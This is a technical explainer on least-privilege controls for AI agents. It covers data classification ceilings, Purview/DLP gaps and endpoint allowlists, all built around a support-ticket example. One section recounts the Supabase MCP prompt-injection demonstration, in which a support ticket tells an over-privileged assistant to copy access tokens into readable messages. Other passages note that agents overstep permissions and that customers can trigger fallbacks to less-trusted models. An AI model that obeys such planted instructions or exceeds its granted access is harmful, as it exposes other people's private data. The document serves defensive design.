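Many companies want agents because nobody has to specify the steps. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* argues that the authority an agent needs depends on its task and may change as the work reveals new subgoals. A fixed set of permissions wide enough for every task therefore gives the agent more than most tasks require, and an attacker can use the extra permissions by injecting an instruction. A narrower set blocks legitimate work. Suppose a customer writes that the problem is the same as in a ticket from March. The agent may need the March ticket to write a good summary, but its role doesn't let it read the ticket because nobody assigned it to the agent. Google accepts that fixed controls can restrict versatile agents too much.

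A system could instead infer what the user wants and grant whatever that requires. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by Cloudflare, Silverlock objects that an attacker can shape the inferred intent through the same text the agent reads. A malicious ticket can also mention "my ticket from March" and give another customer's ticket number. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises a similar problem with systems that derive permissions from a written request, since a manipulated prompt may contain requests for more than the user intended.

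Models also misjudge permissions when nobody is attacking them. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which leading models withheld access that tasks needed and granted access they didn't need. It also reports that an Anthropic classifier missed 17% of a curated set of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) offers a way to use inferred intent without trusting it fully. The inference may narrow the agent's fixed authority but never widen it:

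permitted calls = calls in the role ∩ calls that fit the inferred intent

If an attacker corrupts the inference, the agent can still do no more than its role allows. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) similarly keeps the role as the lasting outer limit and, within it, gives an agent only the tool for its current step, so that it can't send email while using a calculator.

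To handle the March ticket, the company could add an operation to the role that lets the agent read earlier tickets from the same customer. The ticket system can verify who filed each ticket, so nothing the customer writes can extend the permission to other customers' tickets. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests granting access in stages, with limited exploration first and a separate approval for anything further. For example, the agent might see the dates and titles of earlier tickets, then ask an employee to release one.

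Approvals become less useful as they multiply. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of three months of Gmail requests, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of them, depending on the type of user. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a company whose users approved 93% of a coding agent's permission prompts, which suggests that many people had little reason to read them closely. For an agent that handles hundreds of tickets a day, allowing the extra read operation seems better than asking for hundreds of approvals.

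Even a well-fitted role applies to each request separately, so it doesn't restrict how requests combine. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes sequences of individually permitted actions that together do something the user never asked for. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes adding a list of forbidden combinations to the role and the task context. A company could use such a list to stop an agent from having access to customer records and outside email at the same time.

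### How roles grow

Roles tend to expand after they are designed. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only involves reading. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, the team grants more access than the fixes require. The ticket agent's role could expand in the same way if someone asked it to close duplicate tickets and the nearest available permission also allowed deletion.

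Excess permissions are common in published software for agents. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, which are packages that extend what an agent can do, and confirmed that 6,590 (almost 10%) were over-privileged. The figure doesn't cover the roles that companies define for their agents, which outsiders can rarely inspect.

Silverlock proposes a Grant Review Loop to correct roles using evidence from logs. The logs come from the components that permit or refuse each call, because an attacker could influence the agent's own report of what it did. If a permission goes unused across many successful runs, the loop proposes removing it. If the same refusal recurs in failed runs, and both the task's definition and the data's owner support the request, the loop proposes adding the permission. A person decides on each proposal, and changes apply only to future tasks, so an agent can't widen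 its access during a run.

If the ticket agent tried to open a customer's earlier tickets in 30 of its last 200 runs, and employees had to rewrite the summary each time, that would be good evidence that the agent needs the extra read operation. Thirty refused calls to the contract endpoint would be much weaker evidence for allowing those calls, since one customer could have caused them all. Silverlock warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. An unused permission can also mislead reviewers, because it may exist for a rare recovery procedure. *The Agent Access Model* reports no measurements of how well the loop works.

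Reviewing permissions one at a time can also miss that several reasonable roles may together allow a harmful chain of actions, so Microsoft recommends analysing an agent's total access. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) extends the analysis to groups of agents. If the contract assistant reads the ticket agent's summaries, a customer's hidden instruction could reach an agent allowed to call the contract endpoint.

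### The Supabase demonstration

In 2025, a team called General Analysis showed how a support ticket could lead an over-privileged agent to expose a private database on Supabase, a platform that many small software projects use. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes the team's description. A developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets. The assistant reaches the database through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which uses a standard for connecting models to tools. One ticket contains instructions to copy access tokens from a private table into the ticket's messages, where the attacker can read them.

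The assistant could do this because it connected with a database role that bypasses row-level security, the rules that determine which rows each user may see. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, a security vendor's analysis, adds that the human support employee in the demonstration had a limited role with no rights to the sensitive tables. The assistant therefore had far more access than the person who answered the tickets, and anyone who could file a ticket could exploit that access, which made the assistant a confused deputy.

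Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) confirms the mechanism but disputes some of the alarm. The case was a demonstration, and Supabase knew of no customer that had suffered such a leak. The company also says that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security, though it acknowledges that the server in this case ran with higher privilege. The two accounts are compatible because the database still applied its rules to ordinary users but exempted the agent's role. Supabase had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and had experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. It reports that these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it.

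A role built from the task would have done the most to prevent the attack, because it would have limited the ticket agent to reading its assigned ticket and saving a summary. A request for the token table would have failed whatever instructions the ticket contained. A classification ceiling would also have blocked the read if the company had labeled the tokens Restricted and the database had enforced the label. An endpoint allowlist would have made no difference, because the attack didn't need a second model.

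Willison notes that a read-only setting, which Supabase already recommended, would have stopped the attacker from getting the tokens out through the database. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in that mode, since the agent can reveal private data in its answers. A fully read-only ticket agent also couldn't save its summaries. Supabase's firmest advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data. But an agent that summarizes live tickets has to read some of that data, so its safety depends heavily on how few records and fields its role includes.

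## Setting the highest data classification an agent may handle

The ticket agent's role lets it read its assigned ticket, whatever that ticket contains. If a sales manager attaches the terms of a past deal to ticket 4127, the role still allows the agent to read the ticket. The classification ceiling covers this case because it depends on how sensitive the data is.

In the language of classified data, the ceiling is the agent's clearance, the highest classification that a person or program may handle.

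### Reading up and writing down

The standard rules for comparing classifications with clearances come from work on military computers. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, published the first part of a mathematical model of such a computer, and they extended it over the next few years. The finished model has two main rules:

- **No reading up.** A program may read an item only if the item's classification is no higher than the program's clearance.
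- **No writing down.** A program may write to a place only if the place's classification is at least as high as the program's clearance.

For an agent, the read rule is a single comparison:

label(item) ≤ ceiling(agent)

The ticket agent has a ceiling of 2, so it may read Public (0), Internal (1) and Confidential (2) items. It may not read Restricted (3) items because they are above its ceiling.

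The read rule alone isn't enough. *Multilevel Security*, a university tutorial, describes a program that reads Top Secret information and writes it to an Unclassified file, where people without the clearance can see it. The ticket agent could do the same by reading a Confidential ticket and copying a customer's account details to an Internal help page. The write rule forbids this, but in its strict form it also stops the agent from updating that page when it has read only Public material during the run. Some systems therefore track the highest classification the agent has read, called the session label.

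Both rules protect only secrecy. They let a program write to a higher classification, so the ticket agent could add text to a Restricted file it can't read, unless its role forbids that. Sandhu also notes in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* that such controls don't cover covert channels, which are paths that nobody intended for communication, such as the timing of a program's requests.

Metere (2026) applies the Bell-LaPadula model to AI agents in *enclawed*, a gateway framework that adds security controls to the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw for use in places such as hospitals and banks. Metere chose Bell-LaPadula mainly because the rules those organisations face are primarily about disclosure. The comparison is also simple enough to verify formally, and these industries already sort their data into levels. The host program makes every comparison, so an add-on module can't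 override the result. A company can also add a separate model later, without altering this one, to protect data from improper changes.

Metere rejected roles as the main control because they don't account for data sensitivity. The ticket agent needs a classification ceiling for the same reason. Attribute-based policies can express more than roles can, but Metere considers them harder to verify and more likely to drift. The company can still put the read rule into an attribute-based policy.

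Enclawed doesn't include an identity system. It can compare a clearance with a label, but the company has to establish which agent is making each request and attach the right clearance to each session. It also has an "open" mode that only warns about violations, so installing it doesn't guarantee that it blocks them.

### From a ladder to a lattice

Suppose HR keeps personnel files in the same system as customer tickets. A ticket about a wrong invoice and a file about an employee's sick leave are both Confidential, so the read rule lets a ticket agent with a ceiling of 2 read both. Raising the personnel file to Restricted would keep the ticket agent out, but every agent cleared for Restricted deals could still read it.

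The usual solution is to add categories, also called compartments, to the level. A label then has a level ℓ and a set of categories C, and an agent may read an item only if both of these conditions hold:

- ℓ(item) ≤ ℓ(agent)
- C(item) ⊆ C(agent)

The second condition means that the agent needs every category on the item. If the ticket agent has level 2 and the category "support", the results are:

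| Item | Level and categories | Level alone | Level and categories together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public price list | 0, none | Permit | Permit |
| Support ticket | 2, {support} | Permit | Permit |
| Personnel file | 2, {personnel} | Permit | Refuse |
| Terms of a past deal | 3, {sales} | Refuse | Refuse |

The support ticket and the personnel file are now incomparable, meaning clearance for one doesn't include clearance for the other. Labels of this kind form a lattice, so any two have a lowest label that covers both, with the higher of their levels and all their categories. A document that combines the ticket and the file gets level 2 and {support, personnel}, so the ticket agent can't read it.

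Three categories can be combined in eight ways, which makes 32 labels across four classification levels, and somebody has to apply them correctly. A company can leave categories out of the ticket agent's record as long as the agent's role already confines it to customer tickets. Categories become useful when a role is hard to narrow, or when someone may attach a personnel file to a customer's ticket.

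SafeAI, a software kit for controlling agents, uses categories without levels. In its guide, *Agent Identity*, each agent has a list of permitted tools and a list of clearance tags. A support agent with only the tag `personal.pii.email`, which covers email addresses, would fail a check for `personal.financial`. The tags form a hierarchy, so granting `personal.pii` also grants access to email addresses, social security numbers and everything else beneath it. SafeAI refuses any agent it doesn't recognise.

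Named tags suit a company that cares more about kinds of data than degrees of sensitivity. They can't express "up to Confidential" unless someone lists every tag that counts as Confidential. The data tags are also optional in SafeAI's check, so a developer who supplies only the tool's name gets a decision about the tool but not the data.

### Choosing the ceiling

An agent's ceiling depends on the work it does, not on the clearance of the person responsible for it. The ticket agent's owner, a lead engineer, might hold Restricted clearance to repair the deals database. The agent doesn't repair databases, so that clearance doesn't affect its ceiling.

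Without a classification limit of its own, an assistant that runs with a user's permissions can draw on any file the user can open. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, runs each prompt with the permissions of the employee who typed it. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an analyst who can open a library of board papers because a project group gained access three years ago. When the analyst asks about the latest quarter, Copilot summarizes the board papers, even though nobody decided that it should handle them.

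The company can choose the ticket agent's ceiling by counting the data its task requires. Suppose a review of 10,000 past tickets finds 800 that are Public or Internal, 9,000 that are Confidential and 200 that are Restricted:

| Ceiling | Tickets the agent may read |
|---|---|
| Internal (1) | 800 |
| Confidential (2) | 9,800 |
| Restricted (3) | 10,000 |

Raising the ceiling from Internal to Confidential makes the agent useful. Raising it again would add only 200 tickets, which employees can summarize themselves, and a successful prompt injection could then expose the company's most sensitive data. The agent couldn't summarize those tickets anyway, because the summary endpoint accepts data only up to Confidential.

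The company should also store the ceiling by name, or record which ladder its number refers to. Enclawed comes with five ladders. Metere ranks Restricted 3 in the default ladder but 2 in a simpler three-level one. If an administrator switched to the simpler ladder and left the ticket agent's ceiling at 2, the agent would gain access to Restricted data without anyone editing its record.

### A ticket with one Restricted attachment

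Ticket 4127 contains thirty Confidential messages and one Restricted attachment, the sales manager's deal terms. If the system labels the ticket as a single item, the label is max(2, 3) = 3, or Restricted, and the agent can't read any of it. The company can refuse the whole ticket, remove the Restricted part or send the ticket to a person.

Refusal is the safest option but the least useful, since one restricted attachment can block thirty harmless messages. Refusals also have to be visible to the user. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls* warns that when agents with their own identities can't open an encrypted file, they fail without telling the user or the owner, so an employee might keep waiting for a summary that will never arrive.

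Removing the attachment works well if the ticket system labels it separately. The harness gives the agent the messages but withholds the file, and the summary includes a notice that an attachment is missing, so the employee knows to open it. The notice may need to omit the file's name, because a name like "Renewal discount for Northgate" reveals part of the contents. Purview, Microsoft's software for labeling and protecting company data, has this weakness. Microsoft says a file that Purview's rules exclude from Copilot's answers can still appear among the citations.

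Deleting only the sensitive words is riskier. Enclawed's scanner replaces text that matches known patterns, such as card numbers and sensitivity markings, with "[REDACTED]". Metere calls it a backstop because it can't detect paraphrased secrets or text inside images. If a message in the thread says the customer "got the same deal as last year's biggest buyer", the scanner would probably leave it in. The component that redacts the text must also be cleared for the original, and lowering the label of what remains is a declassification, which needs its own authorization.

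Tickets that make no sense without the attachment should go to a person. Enclawed has an approval queue in which an agent proposes an action and waits until someone allows or denies it. For Restricted data, the queue should instead pass the ticket to an employee with Restricted clearance, who writes the summary. Offering "allow" would let one hurried click override the ceiling. In November 2026, Microsoft made it easier to direct people by letting companies add their own compliance link to the message that appears when a rule blocks Copilot from using content, according to *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026).

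The ticket agent should by default withhold a separately labeled attachment and summarize the rest. If the messages are Restricted or quote the attachment, the whole ticket should go to a person.

### Where labels come from

The read rule compares two numbers, and its result is only as reliable as the item's label. That label can come from the system that stores the data, the item's author or an automatic classifier.

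Labels applied by the source system are usually the most dependable. The deals database holds only Restricted terms, so it can mark every export Restricted, and the ticket system can mark every new ticket Confidential because most contain customers' details. But the label has to reach each item. In Purview, a Confidential label on a team's workspace doesn't pass to the chat messages inside it, and Microsoft notes that Copilot Chat doesn't recognise labels on data from outside sources that a company connects to it.

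Authors know things that a system can't detect, such as whether a discount is already public. But they also forget to apply labels, and they have a reason to choose a lower label when a higher one would lock out their colleagues.

A classifier reads the content and estimates its level using patterns or a trained model. Cryptosmith's *Observations on Multi-Level Security*, which concerns military secrets, argues that it is often impossible to build a tool that identifies sensitivity from unmarked material alone. Business data has the same problem, since "12% off for three years" could be an advertisement or the central term of a Restricted deal.

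When the sources disagree, the company can take the highest label:

label = max(source, author, classifier)

If the ticket system assigns level 2, an employee chooses 1 and the classifier estimates 3, the ticket takes the highest level, 3 (Restricted). A label that is too low then does harm only if no other source gives a high enough one. The disadvantage is that over-classified tickets accumulate, so someone needs the authority to lower their labels.

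Unlabeled data should count as too sensitive to read, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. Customers don't label their complaints, so this rule would block the agent from reading any ticket without the automatic Confidential label. The agent should not open an unlabeled spreadsheet from an unknown folder until somebody classifies it.

By contrast, a Purview rule for Copilot that looks for particular labels blocks no files in an unlabeled library, as Bertram points out, because it has nothing to match. Microsoft plans to partly fix this in Copilot Cowork, which carries out longer tasks across several applications. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), a new control will keep unlabeled files and emails out of Cowork's answers if Purview has already classified them as sensitive. Microsoft expects to release it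 in January 2027.

### What classifier errors cost

Suppose the company relies on a classifier to find the 200 Restricted tickets among its 10,000. The classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,800:

| | Flagged as Restricted | Passed to the agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted tickets | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| All other tickets | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 484 | 9,516 | 10,000 |

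The ten missed tickets keep their Confidential label, so the read rule permits them, as designed. The agent then sends them to an endpoint that the company hasn't approved for Restricted data.

The 294 false alarms are usable tickets that the agent can't summarize. They make up about 61% of everything the classifier flags, even though it is wrong about only 3% of ordinary tickets, because ordinary tickets are far more common. If an employee spends two minutes checking each false alarm, checking them all takes almost ten hours. The employee may also start to assume that every flag is wrong.

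A more cautious setting misses fewer Restricted tickets but wrongly blocks more of the others. If the classifier caught 99% of Restricted tickets but wrongly flagged 8% of the rest, it would miss 2 and wrongly block 784. The company would prevent eight more exposures but block 490 more tickets, or about 61 for each exposure prevented. That may be justified for deal terms but not for data that would do less damage if exposed.

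Labels from the source system reduce both missed tickets and false alarms. If 150 of the 200 tickets are Restricted only because of a file from the deals database, and that file arrives with its label, the classifier has to find only the other 50. If it catches 95% of those, it would miss two or three. The company could then also use a less cautious setting, which would produce fewer false alarms.

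### Sensitivity labels in Microsoft Purview

A Purview label doesn't necessarily restrict anything. Microsoft lets a company apply labels without protection settings to see where its sensitive data is. Bertram therefore advises checking what a label enforces, since a file can be marked Highly Confidential even when no Copilot rule refers to that label.

For more protection, a company can have the label encrypt the file and withhold the EXTRACT right, which is permission to copy text out. Copilot can't summarize the file without that right, even if it has permission to view it. A separate label setting stops Office applications from sending a file's content to Microsoft for analysis. Since October 2026 that setting has blocked all content-analysis features in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, according to Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features*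 (2026). Bertram cautions that the content remains available to Copilot in Teams and Copilot Chat.

The control closest to a maximum classification is a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that blocks Copilot from processing items with certain labels. In Microsoft's example, a company excludes files labeled Personal or Highly Confidential. The rule matches specific labels and doesn't compare their levels, so if the company later created a label above Highly Confidential, Copilot could process files with that label until someone added it to the rule.

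DLP rules also have gaps. Microsoft lists emails sent before 2025 and calendar invitations as unsupported, and the rules can't scan a file that an employee uploads into a prompt. The rules originally covered only files in Microsoft's own cloud storage. itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, which reproduces a Microsoft notice, describes an update that extends them to local files and other locations. A changed rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, which is a long time during an incident.

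Microsoft warns that DLP policies written for users and groups silently leave out agents with their own identities. Administrators have to add each agent, or a group containing it, by name, and any agent they forget is not restricted by the policy. Encryption blocks agents by default. Even if a label grants access to everyone in the organisation, an agent can't open the file until someone grants it the right to view and extract.

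New documents can end up without labels too. Since July 2026, files that Copilot generates have inherited the highest label in the data it used. Kusenberg (2026) confirmed this in *Copilot Created the Document* with a test report that was labeled Highly Confidential. According to Microsoft, content from agents in Agent 365, its system for managing agents with their own identities, inherits no label. If the company built the ticket agent there, the agent's summary of a Confidential ticket would start out unlabeled, and a rule that looks for labels would not apply to it.

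### The Copilot failure of early 2026

In early 2026, several outlets reported that Copilot had summarized emails labeled Confidential despite rules forbidding it. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to ITPro that Copilot Chat could return content from such emails (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*).

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that a code error caused Copilot to pick up emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, even though the companies had labeled the emails and written DLP rules to exclude them from Copilot. Other folders appeared to be unaffected.

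Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft's service advisory is dated 3 February. A fix was reaching customers by 10 February. Fox News says the bug began on 21 January, but it could be older if that was only the day customers reported it.

A ceiling exists to keep an agent away from data that the people around it may read. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* objects that Copilot processed data the companies had decided it should not process, and says the user's clearance was not the issue. Microsoft said in its defence that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see. That limits the harm considerably, because the user had written the emails, but TechRepublic's objection is stronger for anyone setting a ceiling.

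The labels and rules were right, but the software didn't enforce the rules in two of the places where it looked for data, a lapse in complete mediation. Encryption might not have helped either, because emails in someone's own Sent Items and Drafts are often encrypted by that person. Microsoft explains that whoever encrypts an item always keeps the EXTRACT right, so Copilot can still return it to them.

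A simple test could have exposed the error. After the fix, a writer at Microsoft 365 for IT Pros sent a Confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot reported that a message existed but refused to disclose its content. The company can test the ticket agent the same way by putting a dummy Restricted item everywhere the agent can read, including closed tickets, archives, attachments and unsent replies. The test should cover all of these places because a check that works on open tickets may never run on archived ones. The company should repeat it after each software update.

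## Choosing which model endpoints an agent may call

The ceiling lets the ticket agent read Confidential tickets. But to summarize one, the harness has to send the text to a language model, which may run on another company's computers. The endpoint allowlist controls which endpoints can receive that text and return answers.

### A model call is a write followed by a read

When the harness calls the summary endpoint, it sends a prompt containing the ticket, which discloses the ticket to whoever runs the endpoint. The harness then adds the endpoint's answer to the agent's context, where the answer can influence every later step. In access-control terms, the call is a write followed by a read, and the agent needs permission for both.

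In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey from November 2026, Zhou and Zhang treat permission to disclose data as separate from permission to read it. In their example, an assistant preparing a report from approved records can process them locally or send them to a hosted service. Permission to read the records is enough for local processing, but the hosted service is a new recipient, so using it requires permission to disclose them. Zhou and Zhang also point out that revoking access can't recall information a recipient already has. The permission check therefore has to happen before the harness sends the prompt.

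The company can support both checks by recording two values for each endpoint. The input limit is the highest data classification that the company has approved the endpoint to receive. The output label is the highest classification that the endpoint's answer may contain. A call is acceptable only if both of these conditions hold:

- label(prompt) ≤ input limit(endpoint)
- output label(endpoint) ≤ ceiling(agent)

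The output label depends on what sits behind the endpoint. If the endpoint has no documents of its own, its answer is normally no more sensitive than the prompt. If it searches a collection of documents, the answer may repeat anything in them:

output label = max(label(prompt), highest label among the connected documents)

The summary endpoint has no connected documents, so a Confidential ticket produces a Confidential summary. The contract endpoint searches past deals, so even a Public prompt can produce a Restricted answer (max(0, 3) = 3). The company could lower that label by filtering the search to documents the caller may read, but the label would then depend on the filter working correctly.

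The contract endpoint has the higher input limit, so a company that checked only what its agents send would let the ticket agent call it, even though the answer exceeds that agent's ceiling. Approving an endpoint for very sensitive data therefore doesn't make it suitable for every agent, and the documents that justify the approval may be a reason to keep most agents away from it.

### Two endpoints with the same model

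Suppose the company runs the same model behind both endpoints. They could still differ in all of these ways:

| Property | Summary endpoint | Contract endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Provider terms | Standard business contract | Contract that also covers Restricted data |
| Region | Any data centre in the EU | One named data centre |
| Retention | Provider keeps prompts for 30 days | Provider keeps nothing |
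| Connected documents | None | Past deals |
| Tools | None | Can save a draft in the contract system |
| Cost per call | $0.02 | $0.60 |
| Business authority | Notes for an employee | A draft that sales staff may send |

Terms, region and retention determine the input limit. The company needs to know who receives the prompt, which may not be the firm it pays. Snowflake's *The question every enterprise CISO is asking* explains that a customer's call to Claude, GPT or Gemini ends at an endpoint run by a cloud provider, such as AWS for Claude. Snowflake says neither it nor the model providers train on customer data. Retention can also vary by model, since AWS stores prompts and answers for some models to detect abuse. In Krishnaprasad's *Building an Enterprise Agent Platform*, Salesforce describes a layer that masks sensitive information and prevents outside model providers from keeping customer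 data. Such a layer could justify a higher input limit, but the company should confirm that the layer is switched on for the endpoint it uses.

The connected documents determine the output label. Neither value reflects tools, cost or business authority, so the company needs an allowlist as well as the two comparisons. If the contract endpoint saves a draft in the contract system, the draft stays there even if the harness discards the answer. At the prices in the table, summarizing 9,800 tickets costs $196 at the summary endpoint and $5,880 at the contract endpoint.

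Business authority concerns what people do with the answer. An employee reads a summary as notes and can correct it, but a customer who receives a contract in the company's usual format may take it for an offer. An endpoint that drafts contracts from a public template and draws on no past deals would pass both comparisons but still not belong on the ticket agent's list.

### Approval tables

An organisation with many endpoints can publish a table of which services may receive which data. Langiu (2026), in *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling*, a paper from Italy's National Research Council, proposes four tiers of services that could serve as the basis for one:

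| Tier | Services | What they may receive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Free or untrusted public models | Prompts with everything sensitive removed |
| 1 | Standard commercial services | Low-risk prompts that an ordinary confidentiality agreement can cover |
| 2 | Services hosted in a particular jurisdiction, such as the EU | Prompts that have to stay under that jurisdiction's rules |
| 3 | Dedicated or on-premise systems that the institution manages | Prompts with the highest risk |

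The tiers combine sensitivity with location, although they resemble the scale from Public to Restricted. An Internal staff list may have to stay in the EU because it contains personal data, while a more sensitive technical design may have no such restriction. The company would do better to record permitted regions separately, as it does with categories, than to raise the staff list's classification to keep it in the EU.

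A table like this sets input limits only. That is enough for an employee who wants to know whether a document may go into a chatbot. For an agent, the company has to add a column for the output label, and someone has to review each row when a provider changes its terms.

### Allowlists and blocklists

Suppose the company has 40 agents and 25 endpoints, which makes 1,000 possible agent-endpoint pairs. If each agent needs two endpoints, an allowlist needs 80 entries and a blocklist needs 920. If administrators forget 1% of the entries, the allowlist wrongly blocks about one pair, while the blocklist wrongly permits about nine. Another endpoint would add 40 pairs, which only the blocklist would permit by default.

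Cloud platforms support both allowlists and denylists. AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock*, a guide to Amazon's service for running many companies' models, includes one organisation-wide policy that denies every model except Amazon's and Anthropic's. Another policy denies only Anthropic's models. The first is an allowlist, but an allowlist that uses patterns such as `anthropic.*` will also admit matching models that don't exist yet.

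Databricks' *Tutorial* on model permissions mainly shows how to grant access to every model outside one excluded family, which makes new models in other families available automatically. For closer control, it suggests granting access only to models that an administrator has tagged as approved. The company running the ticket agent also has to remove a default permission that lets every user and service identity in the account run the built-in models. Until it does, neither approach restricts the agent.

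Explicit denials are useful even with an allowlist. Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* says that a deny rule in Agent Gateway overrides any allow rule. The company could deny all support agents access to the contract endpoint. If someone later granted the ticket agent access to a whole registry of endpoints, the denial would still apply.

### How finely each platform separates endpoints

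The ticket agent's record permits it to call "the summary endpoint", but a platform can enforce this limit only if its permissions distinguish the summary endpoint from the contract endpoint. Many permissions refer to models rather than endpoints.

An ordinary Bedrock permission specifies a model. AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock* shows how to deny a user access to one model. The policy has to list three actions to block ordinary, streaming and batch requests. If both of the company's endpoints use that model, the policy can't allow one and block the other.

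An inference profile is a named route to a model in Bedrock, and it allows finer control than permitting or blocking the model itself. AWS's *Prerequisites for inference profiles* describes a policy that lets a role run a model only through one named profile. The policy must also permit the underlying model, but only when the call goes through that profile, because otherwise the role could call the model directly. AWS re:Post's *Enforce Amazon Bedrock Usage Through Tagged Application Inference Profiles Using SCPs* gives two organisation-wide policies that make tagged profiles the only permitted route. These policies are meant to attribute costs to teams, but a company could use the same arrangement to give summaries and contracts separate profiles.

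AWS also lets a company attach a policy to the private network connection through which its software reaches Bedrock, for example to let one role run one model. AWS warns that this policy applies only to traffic that uses that connection. The organisation-wide policies apply whichever connection the caller uses, but they don't cover callers from outside the organisation's accounts, so a company may need both.

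A rule in Google's gateway can name a registered endpoint. For unregistered destinations, a rule can match the host, path and method of the request, so it can separate two services at the same host if their paths differ. A rule that permits hosts ending in `example.com` would also permit `notexample.com`. Rules for registered endpoints avoid this problem because they compare whole names.

Snowflake, a data platform with built-in models, is replacing its account-wide list of allowed models with permissions for each model and role. Under the old system, an agent could use a model if its role had access or the model was on the list, so a narrow role did little to restrict the agent if the list was long. Snowflake will finish retiring the list in January 2027. A role that covers all models will also gain access to models added later, while roles for specific models will not. The new permissions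 are still set by model, so they can't allow one endpoint and block another that serves the same model.

Databricks' *Custom model services* describes a control closer to the ticket agent's allowlist. A company can create a named service, such as `legal-review`, and give only the legal team access to it. By default, only the service's owner can call it. The platform checks that the owner has permission to use the underlying model, so callers don't need their own. The company could create two services on the same model and give the ticket agent access to only one.

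LiteLLM is a gateway that gives software one interface to many model providers. Each of its keys can carry a list of permitted models. LiteLLM's *Restrict Model Access* explains that the gateway hides unlisted models from the key's holder and blocks calls to them. If a key belongs to a team, the team's list must permit the model too. According to LiteLLM's *How Key-Based Auth Works*, an empty list imposes no restriction at the level where it is set. In the company's own records, `endpoints: []` would mean that the agent may call nothing, so a script that copied this value into LiteLLM could let the agent call any model.

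| Control | What it can permit | Can it separate two endpoints on one model? |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock model permission | A model | No |
| Bedrock inference profile | A named route to a model | Yes, with a profile for each |
| Google Agent Gateway | A registered endpoint, or a host and path | Yes |
| Snowflake model role | A model | No |
| Databricks model service | A named service | Yes |
| LiteLLM key | A name defined in the gateway | Yes, with a name for each |

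Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a comparison of two sets. Everything the implementation allows must also be something the approved policy allows:

effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the policy allows

Their example is a policy that permits sending one summary to Alice. If the system turns it into a general permission to send mail, the mail service can verify the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob. Similarly, permission to call the summary endpoint can become permission to run the model behind it. The ticket agent couldn't get the past deals from the model alone, because the model doesn't contain them. But if the contract endpoint checks only whether the caller may run the model, it will accept the ticket agent's call. The contract endpoint therefore needs its own permission check.

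A list of permitted endpoints works only if the agent's calls pass through the control that enforces it. Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure the AI Gateway* recommends sending all traffic between agents and models through one gateway, because an organisation can't enforce consistent rules on agents that connect directly. If the harness holds a provider's API key and has open internet access, it can call the provider directly and bypass the gateway's list.

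### How permitted calls end up elsewhere

An allowlist entry names an endpoint, and the model behind that endpoint can change. Databricks presents this as an advantage because a company can replace the model behind a support assistant without changing the assistant. The company can also send 10% of the traffic to a new model as a trial, and that model may belong to an outside provider. If the company ran such a trial on the summary endpoint, about 980 of 9,800 tickets would go to the new model while the ticket agent's record stayed at version 7.

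Access groups have the same effect. When an administrator adds a model to an access group in LiteLLM, every key with that group gains access to the model, even though the keys' own records don't change. Permissions can also fail to carry over when a model gets a new name. Databricks' *Migration Guide* warns customers of an earlier preview that permissions set on individual models don't automatically apply to the new services that expose those models. A company that had restricted a model would also have to check the permissions on the service.

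The company can handle a name with several destinations by using the most cautious value for each half of the call:

- input limit(name) = the lowest input limit of any destination
- output label(name) = the highest output label of any destination

If the summary endpoint had a backup approved only for Internal data, its input limit would fall to min(2, 1) = 1, and the ticket agent could no longer send it Confidential tickets. Removing the backup would restore the limit of 2. The limit should be recalculated before any change of destination takes effect.

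Backup models are common because models fail. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes automatic switching to another model after a general error, a provider's refusal of the content, or a prompt that exceeds the model's maximum length. An administrator can also set a default backup for any model that fails. LiteLLM's *Budget fallbacks* adds a switch when a key has spent its budget for one model. A customer could trigger some of these switches by pasting a very long error log into a ticket, which could make the prompt too long, or by adding alarming text, which could provoke a refusal. If the backup is less trusted than the original, the customer can therefore cause the ticket to be sent to a less trusted model.

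LiteLLM applies access checks to fallbacks, so the ticket agent's key would also need permission for the backup's name. This protection is weaker if the two deployments share a name, which LiteLLM allows, because permission for that name covers both. Administrators can query the gateway for a model's configured fallbacks, with a separate request for each type of fallback. The logs record the model the caller requested and the number of fallback attempts, so an investigator can find tickets that went to a backup.

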